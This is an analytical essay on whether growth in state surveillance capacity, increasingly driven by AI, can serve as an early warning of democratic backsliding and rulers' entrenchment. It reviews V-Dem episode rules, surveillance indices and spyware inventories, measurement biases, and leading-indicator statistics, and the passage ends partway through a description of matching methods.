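# Surveillance Capacity as an Early Warning of AI-Enabled Political Entrenchment

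## Democratic backsliding, entrenchment and the claim about surveillance

Democratic backsliding is a substantial decline in the institutions that make elections free and governments accountable, usually caused by an elected government. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* found that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had declined since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders remove the checks on their own office step by step, had increased. Meanwhile, states have gained better tools for watching people, and AI is making those tools cheaper. This raises the question of whether growth in surveillance capacity gives early warning that a government is making itself hard to remove. Surveillance capacity here means a state's ability to collect information about people, identify them, link and analyse the records, and act on the results.

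Suppose an elected government buys a system that matches faces on street cameras to the national identity register. Two years later, its majority in parliament replaces several judges of the constitutional court. Two elections after that, it stays in office even though most voters want it gone. The purchase is the earliest possible warning, but alone it might mean very little. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, observe that military juntas and democratic governments alike want facial recognition and "safe city" systems. Replacing the judges is much stronger evidence of what the government intends, but it leaves less time to respond, and by the last election a warning would be too late.

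The later steps resemble events in El Salvador. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced Supreme Court judges. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits.

Early warning matters because each step of democratic backsliding tends to be small and legally ambiguous. Haggard and Kaufman argue in *Backsliding* that this disorients the public, which often cannot see what is happening until it is too late to respond.

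### What counts as backsliding

Haggard and Kaufman define backsliding as the incremental erosion of democratic institutions, rules and norms by duly elected governments. They look for damage to free and fair elections, basic political rights and civil liberties, and horizontal accountability, meaning the checks that courts, legislatures and other state bodies place on a government. The definition excludes coups and "self-coups", in which a sitting leader abruptly seizes full power. They call backsliding "erosion" if the country remains a democracy and "reversion" if it ends up under authoritarian rule. They also hold that backsliding appears to require the executive to control the legislature, because otherwise it cannot rewrite the laws on judges, the press or elections.

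Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, put the same idea in terms of constraints. They describe backsliding as removing the rules that determine who can vote, run for office, make the executive disclose information or block it from acting alone.

Autocratization is a wider term than backsliding and covers any substantial loss of democratic features, whatever the regime. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, prefer it partly because a dictatorship becoming harsher cannot sensibly be called "democratic" backsliding. They place democratic decline, democratic breakdown and the hardening of an autocracy on one continuum. Grillo and colleagues instead treat backsliding and autocratization as separate processes. They argue partly that autocracies with strong institutions last longer than those built around one person, so an autocracy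 with stronger institutions is not simply closer to democracy.

The disagreement matters for any study of surveillance. If monitoring grows before decline in autocracies but not in democracies, a study that pools the two could report a general pattern that holds only in autocracies.

### How V-Dem turns scores into episodes

Most of the numbers in this field come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' institutions each year. Some of what it scores is easy to look up, such as whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive. Judging whether the legislature actually does so is harder, so V-Dem asks experts, typically five for each country and year, from a pool of more than 4,000. Experts differ in strictness and reliability, so V-Dem also has them rate other countries and short descriptions of hypothetical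 cases. A statistical model compares ratings of the same cases to estimate how reliable each expert is and how they read the scale. It weights their answers accordingly and produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

The score that matters for dating declines is the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, build it from five components: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). The formula is

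Index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The first half is a product, so one very low component lowers the whole score sharply. The second half is a weighted average, in which strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A country that scores 0.9 on every component has an index of about 0.75. If its freedom of expression score alone falls to 0.7, the index falls to about 0.65.

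Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, give rules for identifying when an episode begins and ends from a series of such scores. A possible episode of autocratization begins when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts as an episode only if the total fall is at least 0.10. It closes if the index goes five years without a further fall, rises by at least 0.03 in one year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. The end date is the last year of decline. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, chose five years because that is the usual length of an electoral cycle.

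These rules guard against mistaking noise for decline, but they delay detection. A country that loses 0.02 a year does not qualify until the fifth year, when V-Dem dates the start of the decline back to the first. In the extreme cases of Croatia and Cambodia, the first recorded falls date from 2013 and 2016, but both countries joined the list of declining countries only with the data for 2025. A warning sign that appeared in Croatia in 2018 would have come five years after the revised start date but seven years ahead of the list.

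Past scores also change. V-Dem warns on its *Download the data* page against comparing values across releases, because experts may revise their earlier ratings and the panel of experts changes.

Courts are not among the five components. They count toward a different V-Dem measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds checks on the executive and the rule of law. In the invented case, an episode would therefore start only when the press, the opposition parties or the elections suffered, not when the judges were replaced. If monitoring grew between the attack on the court and the attack on the press, it would appear to come before backsliding, although backsliding had already begun by Haggard and Kaufman's definition.

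In Turkey, whether a warning sign counts as early depends on which event it is measured against. The Justice and Development Party won its majority in 2002, and Maerz and colleagues cite evidence that it began intimidating journalists almost immediately. Under their rules, the decline began in 2007 and democracy broke down in 2014. A sign from 2005 would come before the decline but after the first intimidation, while one from 2010 would be early only for the breakdown.

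### How many countries are declining

Nord and colleagues count 44 autocratizing countries at the end of 2025, home to 41% of the world's population. The number of such countries was 12 in 2005 and reached a record 50 in 2021. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline started, and 15 of those are no longer democracies, Georgia and Mexico among the most recent. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last, so it is too soon to say whether they will remain so.

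Maerz and colleagues found that 65 of the 84 declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019 with a known outcome ended in breakdown. Bermeo judged today's forms of backsliding to be more easily reversible than the older mix. The two findings may be compatible, because more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown involved at least one coup, which is an older form of backsliding.

The other 16 countries were autocracies from the start. Fourteen of them held multiparty elections that were not free and fair, and six of those have since become closed autocracies, with no multiparty elections for the executive.

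The fall from 50 to 44 is not good evidence of a recovery. V-Dem may yet add countries to the 2025 count when slow declines pass the threshold. Some countries also left the list because they had become stable autocracies. Nord and colleagues name Russia and Türkiye as countries where the episodes "finished" this way.

### Decline and entrenchment are different outcomes

The score stopped falling in Russia and Türkiye, but their rulers did not necessarily become easier to remove. Rulers are entrenched when they have become much harder to remove by election, protest, court, legislature or revolt of insiders. Entrenchment can follow backsliding in a democracy or deepen in a country that was never democratic. Unlike the start of backsliding, which can be dated, entrenchment is a matter of degree, and it can increase or decrease without much change in the yearly scores.

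A formal model by Grillo and colleagues helps make the idea exact. An incumbent tries to weaken democracy by some amount. An institution such as a court or an opposition party may resist, at some disadvantage to itself, and if it does, it blocks the attempt with a probability that depends on its strength. The amount of weakening that succeeds is r, which is zero if the attempt fails. Voters then decide whether to support the incumbent, who is certain to stay in office if they do and stays with probability φ(r) if they don't. This probability rises or stays the same as r grows. It is close to zero in a working democracy, and a high φ means that the incumbent is entrenched as far as elections are concerned.

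In Luo and Przeworski's model, which the same review covers, this probability starts at zero, and each new act of subversion raises it or leaves it unchanged. A popular incumbent can keep voters' support while making political competition less fair, because voters expect any replacement to be worse. An unpopular incumbent manipulates because it has little other hope of staying in office. Either can become almost fully insulated from voters. The model covers only removal by election, and a full measure of entrenchment would need similar probabilities for removal by protest, the courts and a revolt inside the regime.

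Recent cases show that democratic decline and entrenchment can occur separately. Peru's score on the Liberal Democracy Index has dropped by 0.20 since 2020, one of the larger current falls, but the country went through seven presidents in about five years and nobody looks entrenched in the presidency. The Emir of Kuwait became harder to check in 2024 when he indefinitely dissolved the National Assembly, one of the few remaining constraints on his power. This was not democratic backsliding, because Kuwait was already a closed autocracy.

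Hungary is the most instructive case because voters removed its government in 2026 despite the country's very low score. That score has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest fall on Nord and colleagues' current list, and they have classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, an introduction written with Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes the government's defeat partly to the exposure of corruption and to communication channels outside state-controlled media.

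Entrenchment is "AI-enabled" when AI helps keep rulers in place, so that removing them would be easier without it. Joshi says AI offers such rulers scale, speed and efficiency in sifting messages, bank records, locations and camera footage, at a falling price that poorer states can increasingly afford. Carrozza and colleagues caution that AI is one layer among several, alongside biometric databases, internet filters, payment systems and, in China, a dense network of human informants and local officials. They doubt that it transforms the position of rulers who are already secure. They see more danger in countries still moving towards autocracy, where a government can buy ready-made systems that it could never have built. Once a face-recognition network is connected to the identity register, it is hard to remove, even after the government that bought it has gone.

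### The early-warning claim in five premises

The claim that surveillance gives early warning of AI-enabled entrenchment bundles together several statements about the world, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Outsiders can observe surveillance capacity in time. What counts is the day on which a purchase or a new legal power becomes known, which may be long after the police began to use it.
2. Surveillance capacity rises before backsliding starts. In the invented case the cameras came two years before the new judges. If governments usually change the judges first, new cameras are a symptom of a decline already under way.
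3. It rises less often where no backsliding follows. A sign that is just as common in stable democracies cannot tell an observer which governments to worry about.
4. Greater surveillance capacity helps rulers stay in power. It might do so by raising φ, by stopping protests before they grow, or by exposing disloyal officials.
5. AI preserves these relations or strengthens them. Patterns from the years of wiretaps and paper files need not hold once software reads the files.

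Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If rulers acquire monitoring tools only after they have captured the courts, the tools might still keep them in office for decades. Surveillance capacity would then be a warning sign of entrenchment but not of backsliding. A warning sign can also be useful without being a cause. A government that already plans to hold on to power may buy cameras as part of the plan, and the purchase would be evidence of the plan even if the cameras never worked.

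## What surveillance capacity is and how it is measured

Cameras and contracts are the easiest signs of growing surveillance capacity for outsiders to see, but a camera by itself only produces pictures. Using those pictures against an opponent takes all five of the steps that make up surveillance capacity.

1. Collecting information. The raw material might be street video, call records, social media posts, payments or the contents of a seized phone.
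2. Identifying people. Face recognition puts a name to a face on video. For phone records, a law that makes people show identification when they buy a SIM card does the same job.
3. Joining records. An agency links what different sources hold on one person, for example by searching the tax register and the border database with the same identity number.
4. Analysing. Officers or software pick out what matters, such as everyone whose phone was near two different protests.
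5. Acting. Somebody arrests the person, audits their business, calls their employer or simply lets them know that the police are watching.

A weak step limits the others, so the steps combine more like the half of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index that multiplies its components than the half that averages them. *Authoritarian Surveillance* (Volinz, 2025) describes a basic paradox of surveillance in which states collect far more than people can process, and says AI is rapidly, "and perhaps, wrongly", resolving it. A state that records everything but cannot identify anyone has little power over individuals, although people can do the work of machines at any step, as informants and desk officers did for most of the twentieth century.

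### Capacity, permission and use

Legal authority is one of several things that often grow alongside surveillance capacity and are easy to confuse with it. A parliament can allow an agency to monitor phones when the agency lacks the equipment to do so, and an agency can start watching people before anyone has debated whether it should. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) describes how police in Baltimore secretly photographed the whole city from the air, every second, for up to ten hours a day.

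Surveillance capacity is also distinct from its political use. In 2016 Marseille began working with the Chinese company ZTE on a network of nearly a thousand "intelligent" cameras and an operations centre, with the stated aim of reducing crime. The city gained capacity, but that is not evidence that it watched the mayor's opponents. In Feldstein's view, whether a government uses such systems for repression depends mostly on the quality of its governance, including its human rights record and whether independent institutions can hold it to account. If he is right, this is a problem for early warning, because backsliding removes those institutions, and equipment that was fairly harmless can become dangerous when the courts change, even if the government buys nothing new.

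Censorship restricts what people can say or read, and a government can censor people without knowing who they are. Shutting down the internet even hinders surveillance, because it cuts off posts that the police would otherwise read. Indices of digital repression still tend to include both censorship and surveillance.

Surveillance capacity is hardest to distinguish from general state capacity, the ability to tax, keep registers and deliver services. A good population register helps a state pay pensions, identify people and link their records. Volinz recalls an old assumption that democracies have plenty of information because citizens willingly deal with the authorities, while repressive states have to rely on informants and spies. Volinz considers this incomplete today because liberal democracies also monitor people pervasively. Still, a competent and trusted state may hold better records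 on its citizens than a feared one. When a poor country modernises its registers, its surveillance capacity rises even if no one intends it.

### Three hard cases

A city full of unconnected cameras has a great deal of collection but almost none of the other four steps. After a riot, officers can gather the recordings and look for faces, but they cannot follow a person across the city. When *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, challenged Feldstein's 2019 study, Feldstein replied that an observer can learn little from a few standalone cameras, but much more from a thousand face-recognition cameras in a capital city that are linked to a security operations centre. The five steps lead to the same conclusion. They also suggest recording the date when the city connects the cameras and adds recognition software, because that is when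 capacity jumps. This is possibly years after the cameras went up, and nobody in the street would see any difference.

A spyware licence for fifty phones is almost the reverse. Spyware gives its operator remote access to nearly everything on a phone, including its microphone and camera. The agency chooses its targets first, so identification is easy, and a few officers can read what the spyware collects. All five steps work, but only for those fifty people. This is still surveillance capacity, and it may matter a great deal for entrenchment if the fifty are party leaders, judges, editors and wavering ministers. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) describes an investigation of a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that clients of the Israeli company NSO Group had selected. Investigators identified more than a thousand of the people on it, including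 189 journalists and over 600 politicians and officials. Any measure of capacity therefore needs at least two dimensions, how many people a state can watch and how closely.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, argues that social media surveillance is broader than spyware but not necessarily less invasive. Software that sorts millions of posts reveals less about each person than spyware does, but it can lead the police to people they had never heard of.

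The last case is an agency that collects nothing itself and buys location or advertising data from a company. It has surveillance capacity because it can get the information, and who gathered it hardly matters. The seller may already have done the identifying and joining. Volinz sees this merging of state and commercial surveillance as one of the main new developments in the field. This case is the hardest of the three to detect early, because there is no equipment to photograph and the contract may look like an ordinary subscription. The agency can also lose its access if the company stops selling.

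### Counting the systems that governments have

Feldstein's 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment introduced the AI Global Surveillance Index. To build it, one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources for 176 countries. They ranked sources by reliability and accepted the weakest, such as blog posts, only when several other sources supported the same claim. For each country, they recorded whether they found documented evidence of face recognition, "smart policing" or a "safe city" platform. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) defines safe cities as urban networks of thousands of sensors that send data in real time to the people managing the city. Smart policing covers software that guides police responses, investigations and predictions of crime.

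The 2019 count was 75 countries. Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised it to 97 out of 179:

| Type of system | Countries in 2019 | Countries in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Public face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Smart city or safe city | 56 | 64 |
| Social media surveillance | no such category | 38 |
| Any of these | 75 | 97 |

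Part of the rise in the total may come from the added category. Counts of the other three types also rose, but more reporting on the subject would raise them just as more purchases would. The update leaves out automatic passport gates at airports and privately run systems such as shopping mall cameras.

The index doesn't measure how much surveillance technology a country has deployed, so a trial in one district and a national network both count as "present". Feldstein left this out deliberately, arguing that so little was known about how governments used the tools that any score would mostly reflect the researcher's opinion. The index can therefore register a country's first system but not the later growth that a warning sign would have to track.

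IPVM found that, for some countries, the index missed evidence that was easy to find because the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was already selling AI cameras almost everywhere. Other entries relied on ordinary cameras with no AI, including case studies from China and South Korea from 2009. Feldstein accepted several corrections. Governments also hide what they own, and Feldstein left out Hungary, Azerbaijan, Belarus and several other countries because he had only circumstantial evidence. Hungary's democracy had been declining for about ten years by then, so a researcher who took its absence from the index to mean it had no surveillance would have misread one of the most important cases.

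The same problem affects the index's best-known result, that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the regimes in between. Democracies do buy many of these systems, but they also publish more contracts and have more journalists examining them, and the index cannot separate wider use from better reporting.

Carnegie's spyware inventory is based on individual incidents. Feldstein and Kot found that at least 74 governments had contracted with companies for spyware or digital forensics (tools that extract data from phones police have seized) between 2011 and 2023. Forty-four were autocracies and 30 were democracies, a clearer tilt toward autocracies than in the camera data. The December 2020 version listed 65 governments but did not treat forensics as a separate category, so the increase of nine is hard to interpret.

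The inventory leaves out tools that states build themselves, which excludes much of what the United States, Israel, China and Russia can do. It also leaves out network monitoring and "lawful interception", in which a telephone company copies calls for the police. NSO Group, FinFisher and Hacking Team dominate the entries. They were market leaders, but Feldstein and Kot think journalists may have overlooked other companies by following these three so closely. Hackers also stole 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files in 2015, including customer invoices. Governments are therefore much more visible if they bought from a company with poor security than from a discreet one.

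### Asking experts

The main source of yearly scores is the Digital Society Project, which uses V-Dem's methods and surveys hundreds of experts to produce 35 indicators on politics and the internet (V-Dem, *Digital Society Project*). The current release, *Digital Society Project Dataset v8* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), covers 179 countries from 2000 to 2025. A study of timing needs a long series like this, and no other measure here has one nearly as long.

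Only one of the indicators directly measures government monitoring. Experts rate how comprehensively the government or its agents monitor political content on social media, from 0 (virtually all content) to 4 (almost none), so a falling score indicates more surveillance. The rating reflects what governments do, so one that could read every post but chose not to would score 4, the same as one that couldn't read any. The indicator doesn't cover cameras, spyware or purchased data.

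Experts rarely see monitoring happen, but they do see people imprisoned for online posts. The Digital Society Project's *Social Media Monitoring & Arrests* shows that scores for monitoring and for political arrests are highly correlated, and interprets this to mean that governments that watch closely tend to follow up with arrests. That is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if experts inferred the monitoring from the arrests. In that case, the monitoring score would begin to change only once repression was already visible.

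Many researchers combine the monitoring question with others. Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026) combines it with seven, on internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns, social media censorship, arrests, and false information spread at home by the government and by parties. It uses factor analysis to estimate, for each country and year, a single hidden quantity that could explain why the answers tend to move together. Feldstein also publishes a separate index of digital repression "capacity". It combines four variables on a government's ability to filter the internet, shut it down, defend its own networks and regulate online content, but includes no measure of its ability to watch people.

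The latest headline figures on digital repression come from Joshi and Feldstein's introduction, where Joshi reports that the average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores increased in harsh autocracies such as China and Myanmar, and in countries that had scored low, such as the United States, Argentina and Italy. A higher score means more repression, but scores from factor analysis have no natural unit. They place countries relative to one another, so 0.16 does not mean that governments repress 16% of people or that 16% of governments repress. Nor does the change mean that repression grew by a third, because the scale's zero point is a convention. The average could also have risen without any increase in surveillance, if governments had only shut down the internet more often.

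Joshi adds that 86 countries scored above the mean in 2021 and 91 in 2025. Both counts are roughly half of the dataset's 180 or so countries, as one would expect. If each count uses that year's own mean, it mainly reflects how the scores are spread out and is a poor measure of how much repression there is.

Comparing years also requires using the same formula. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (Feldstein 2022) adjusted five of the variables for the share of people who use social media, since censoring a platform affects fewer people where few use it. The formula for the 2024 update starts from the eight expert scores without that adjustment. The difference between a 2021 score from the older file and a later score from the newer file would therefore reflect the change in method as well as any change in digital repression.

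Freedom on the Net, Freedom House's yearly study, is more detailed but covers fewer countries. It scores 72 countries, home to 89% of the world's internet users, on a 100-point scale. The score draws on 21 indicators in three groups: obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Surveillance belongs to the last group, so most of the score measures other things. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) reports that internet freedom fell for the fifteenth year in a row and attributes the latest fall largely to censorship, offline repression of protests and new limits on speech in democracies. The written country reports are probably more useful for tracking surveillance than the total score.

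That edition covered June 2024 to May 2025 and came out in November, so a monitoring law passed in the first month would not have affected a published score for well over a year. The series is also vulnerable to funding cuts. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) reports that Freedom House lost more than 80% of its programmes and laid off much of its staff after the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025. Freedom on the Net was affected but continued.

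### Requests to companies, and why democracies make more of them

Large platforms publish how often each government asks them for users' data. These reports are reliably dated and don't rely on expert estimates. In *Stalker states*, Panao analysed requests to Facebook from governments in 176 countries between 2013 and 2023 and found that democracies were more likely to make them than authoritarian or hybrid regimes. Governments made a significant share of the requests as emergencies, without a legal warrant. Panao argues that these requests let governments get around constitutional limits on watching their own citizens.

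The finding should end any assumption that routine data-gathering is a mark of autocracy, but it is weaker evidence that democracies watch people more. Police send a company a formal request when they expect it to comply and have no easier way to get the data. Governments that block Facebook, or that can order a local telephone company to hand over everything, have little reason to send such requests. A fall in requests could mean that a government has become more restrained. It could also mean that the government has found a way to take the data without asking, which would be a serious warning sign even though the figures would appear to show an improvement.

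### Technology does not settle how much repression there is

Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, tested whether digital development alone makes governments repressive. If it did, researchers could count internet users instead of using most of these measures. The study covered 83 non-democracies from the second half of the 2010s to 2021. Daminov used Feldstein's Digital Repression Index to measure covert repression, defined as less visible, non-violent methods such as surveillance, censorship and disinformation. The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions under which an outcome nearly always appears. The six conditions included social media use, ties with other autocracies and a record of open repression.

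High social media use was neither necessary nor sufficient for high covert repression. North Korea, South Sudan and Turkmenistan had high covert repression with little social media use, while Singapore, Malaysia, Jordan and Hungary had high social media use without high covert repression. Daminov found that a history of open repression led to high covert repression when combined with any one of three conditions: high social media use, strong ties to other autocracies, or a government that made little claim to rule by law. The combination with social media use predicted the outcome very consistently (0.935, where 1 would mean no exceptions) but accounted for only about 43% of it.

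Daminov measures technology by how many citizens use social media, which reflects how much activity there is to monitor but reveals little about the monitoring tools the state has bought. The outcome measure is also weak, because monitoring is only one of its eight components. And because the study compares countries at roughly one point in time, it cannot show whether the technology or the outcome came first. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that surveillance capacity produces repression wherever it appears, and it suggests that observers should consider the government's record when assessing any new system.

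### Errors that distort the order of events

A measure that is right on average is good enough for most purposes, but using surveillance capacity as an early warning requires accurate dates. An error of two years can make an increase in surveillance that preceded entrenchment look like a result of it. The measures differ in what their dates refer to.

| Measure | Steps it mainly shows | What a date in it refers to |
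|---|---|---|
| AI Global Surveillance Index | Collecting, identifying and some analysing | A span of several years |
| Spyware inventory | All five, for a small number of targets | An incident that often came to light later |
| Digital Society Project monitoring score | Collecting and analysing, as experts perceive them | The year the expert is judging |
| Freedom on the Net | Several, mixed with censorship and access | The twelve months to the end of May |
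| Company reports of data requests | Collecting | The period in which the government asked |

For the first of these, Feldstein says it is "nearly impossible" to tell which systems were in use in a given year. Researchers have also compiled a dataset of surveillance trade deals, which can be used to date individual sales.

Secrecy also delays disclosure. Suppose a government buys spyware in 2014, its democratic decline begins in 2016, and a leak exposes the purchase in 2018. The purchase came two years before the decline, but nobody could have used it as a warning because it became public two years after the decline began. The Hacking Team breach similarly exposed the company's customers all at once, after they had made their purchases. A study of early warning needs both the purchase date and the disclosure date, and most of these sources give one at best.

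Disclosure also depends on politics. A free press is good at finding secret contracts, but democratic backsliding weakens the press, so purchases made before the decline may be better documented than those made after it. Surveillance would then seem to precede backsliding even if governments bought at a steady rate. The records can also be biased in the opposite direction, because a country in decline attracts foreign investigators and a new government may open the old one's files. It is not obvious which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies by country.

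Hindsight may bias expert scores. The Digital Society Project published its first data in 2019, but the series starts in 2000, so experts scored almost two decades of monitoring in retrospect. Someone judging how closely the Turkish government monitored social media in 2012 already knew that democracy broke down in 2014. If that knowledge led them to give 2012 a worse score, the data would show monitoring getting worse before democracy did, even if it hadn't, and would provide a false early warning.

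Researchers actively debate biases of this kind. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) distinguished factual indicators, such as whether a ruling party loses an election and accepts defeat, from those based on experts' judgement. They noted that evidence for a worldwide democratic decline relies heavily on judgement, and suggested that general pessimism might be lowering the scores.

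Two later studies are fairly reassuring. Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, used records of when V-Dem's experts entered their ratings to test whether dramatic events just beforehand affected how they scored the past. The effect was small and appeared mainly on questions directly related to the event. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts and asked a random half of them about democracy worldwide before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), that half rated their country's recent trend at 0.31 and the others at 0.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

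Neither study tests exactly the bias that matters here. Weidmann's effect is strongest for closely related questions, and a spyware scandal is closely related to a question about government monitoring. Marquardt and colleagues looked mainly at pessimism about the world, but the danger for a surveillance score is pessimism about the country itself. They did find a clear association between experts' views of their own country and their ratings. Experts who thought their country's democracy had substantially declined and those who thought it had substantially improved differed by about 16% of the full scale in their ratings of change since 2012 on questions about liberal democracy. The difference was 9% across all the expert questions, many of which are only loosely connected with democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely on local knowledge, and they may well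 be right, since countries in decline tend to get worse in many respects at once. But the same pattern would appear if experts let a general sense of decline influence every answer.

V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert being stricter than another, but it cannot remove this kind of error. If all the experts on a country know what happened later, they may all shift their scores for the same years in the same direction. A drop in the monitoring score a year or two before a drop in the democracy score is therefore weak evidence of a warning, unless a dated contract, law or court record shows the same change.

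## What would make surveillance a leading indicator

Surveillance capacity would be a leading indicator only if it were accurately dated, rose early enough before political entrenchment to leave time for a response, and rose selectively enough to identify the governments to worry about. Economists distinguish leading indicators from coincident ones, which move with the outcome, and lagging ones, which follow it. Building permits tend to fall before a recession, industrial output falls during it, and unemployment often keeps rising after it ends.

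An expansion of monitoring could be a leading, coincident or lagging sign of entrenchment. It leads if a government buys interception equipment two years before it replaces the judges, coincides if parliament passes the surveillance law and the court law in the same session, and lags if the police start watching judges only after the judges have been defiant. A coincident sign could still be valuable, because V-Dem, under its rules, recognises slow declines years after they begin. A sign that outsiders could see at once might confirm a decline long before V-Dem added the country to its list.

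A strong correlation does not show whether an indicator is a leading one. *Explaining the Relationship between Internet and Democracy in Partly Free Countries* (2020) used machine learning to predict democracy scores with 84 to 92% accuracy, and found that online censorship was associated with lower scores. But the study could not determine whether censorship weakened democracy or governments censored more as they became less democratic.

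### Predicting without causing, and causing without predicting

The yield spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, is one of the best-known leading indicators in economics. *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts* (Lahiri and Yang, 2023) evaluates it as a predictor of recessions. The spread partly reflects what investors expect, so it could predict a recession without helping to cause one. Surveillance could work the same way. A government that fears losing the next election might expand monitoring and take over the electoral commission for the same reason. The expansion would then be a good warning of the takeover, but blocking the expansion would not prevent it.

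Something can help cause entrenchment and still be useless as a warning of it. Nearly every state can tap telephones, so even if tapping had helped every government that dismantled a democracy, the ability to do it would not distinguish those governments from the rest. A cause also fails as a warning if it stays secret until the damage is done, or if it matters only alongside something else, such as a captured court, that observers have not measured.

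### Hits, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical group of 100 democracies, 5 begin backsliding within two years. Monitoring expanded beforehand in 4 of those 5 and in 30 of the other 95.

| | Backsliding begins | No backsliding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring expanded | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Monitoring did not expand | 1 | 65 | 66 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of backsliding countries that showed the sign beforehand, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other countries that did not show it, here 65 out of 95, or 68%. Even at these rates, someone who raised an alarm at every expansion would be right only 4 times out of 34, or 12%. That is still better than the base rate of 5%, which is how often an alarm about a country picked at random would be right.

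The likelihood ratio expresses how much the sign should change an observer's mind. It divides the share of backsliding countries that showed the sign by the share of other countries that did:

Likelihood ratio = (4/5) ÷ (30/95) ≈ 2.5

Multiplying the odds before seeing the sign by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. Here the odds rise from 5:95 (1:19) to 4:30 (1:7.5), which is the same 12% probability. For half of the alarms to be right, the ratio would have to be 19. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, monitoring could have expanded in only 4 of the 95 countries that did not decline.

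In this example, only 1 of the 66 countries without a surveillance expansion (1.5%) began backsliding. Surveillance is somewhat better here at showing which countries are probably safe than which are in danger.

A stricter definition of the sign would reduce false alarms but miss more cases. Suppose the observer counts only very large expansions, and these came before 2 of the 5 declines and in 5 of the other 95 countries. The likelihood ratio rises to 7.6 and 2 of the 7 alarms are correct, but 3 of the 5 declines are missed. Which definition is better depends on how people would respond to an alarm. A foundation deciding where to fund court monitors can tolerate many more false alarms than a government considering sanctions can.

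The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common backsliding is in the group. If 20 of every 100 countries were about to decline and the likelihood ratio were still 2.5, 39% of alarms would be correct. A weak sign may therefore be useful when combined with others. For the same reason, governments that screen whole populations for a few dissidents flag mostly the wrong people.

Five declines are also too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. Four out of five is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Real studies can pool cases from many years, but only if the sign meant the same thing throughout.

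### Why the countries that did not decline matter

If monitoring had expanded in four of the five declining democracies and in 76 of the other 95, the rate would be 80% in both groups. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so expanded monitoring would not help predict decline. A researcher who studied only the five declining democracies might still conclude that it was a strong warning sign, because their case histories would be the same whatever had happened in the other 95.

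*How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) uses 63 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2022 to look for patterns in the order in which aspects of democracy decline. A similar study that included surveillance could show whether it usually grows before or after the courts weaken, and so how much lead time to expect. It could not show how often surveillance grows in countries where democracy doesn't decline.

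Van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, criticises research on democratic resilience for this gap and offers a way to fill it. An autocratic counterfactual is a real country that did not decline but closely resembled a declining one in the years before the decline, except perhaps in the feature under study. Van Lit looked for such matches for 50 episodes in which an elected government led the decline of a democracy, and repeated the search 21 times, each time letting a different feature vary.

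One of the tests asks whether it helps if the legislature investigates the executive in practice. For Hungary, where van Lit dates the onset to 2006, the procedure went as follows:

1. It kept only countries in Eastern Europe and excluded Hungary itself.
2. It dropped any candidate that was not within a tolerance of 0.1, on scales from 0 to 1, of Hungary's 2005 scores on three other forms of oversight, such as how routinely the legislature questions officials.
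3. It extended the comparison to 2004 and dropped candidates whose Electoral Democracy Index was below 0.5 in either year.
4. It added up the remaining differences over both years and chose the closest candidate, which was Albania in 2013 and 2014.

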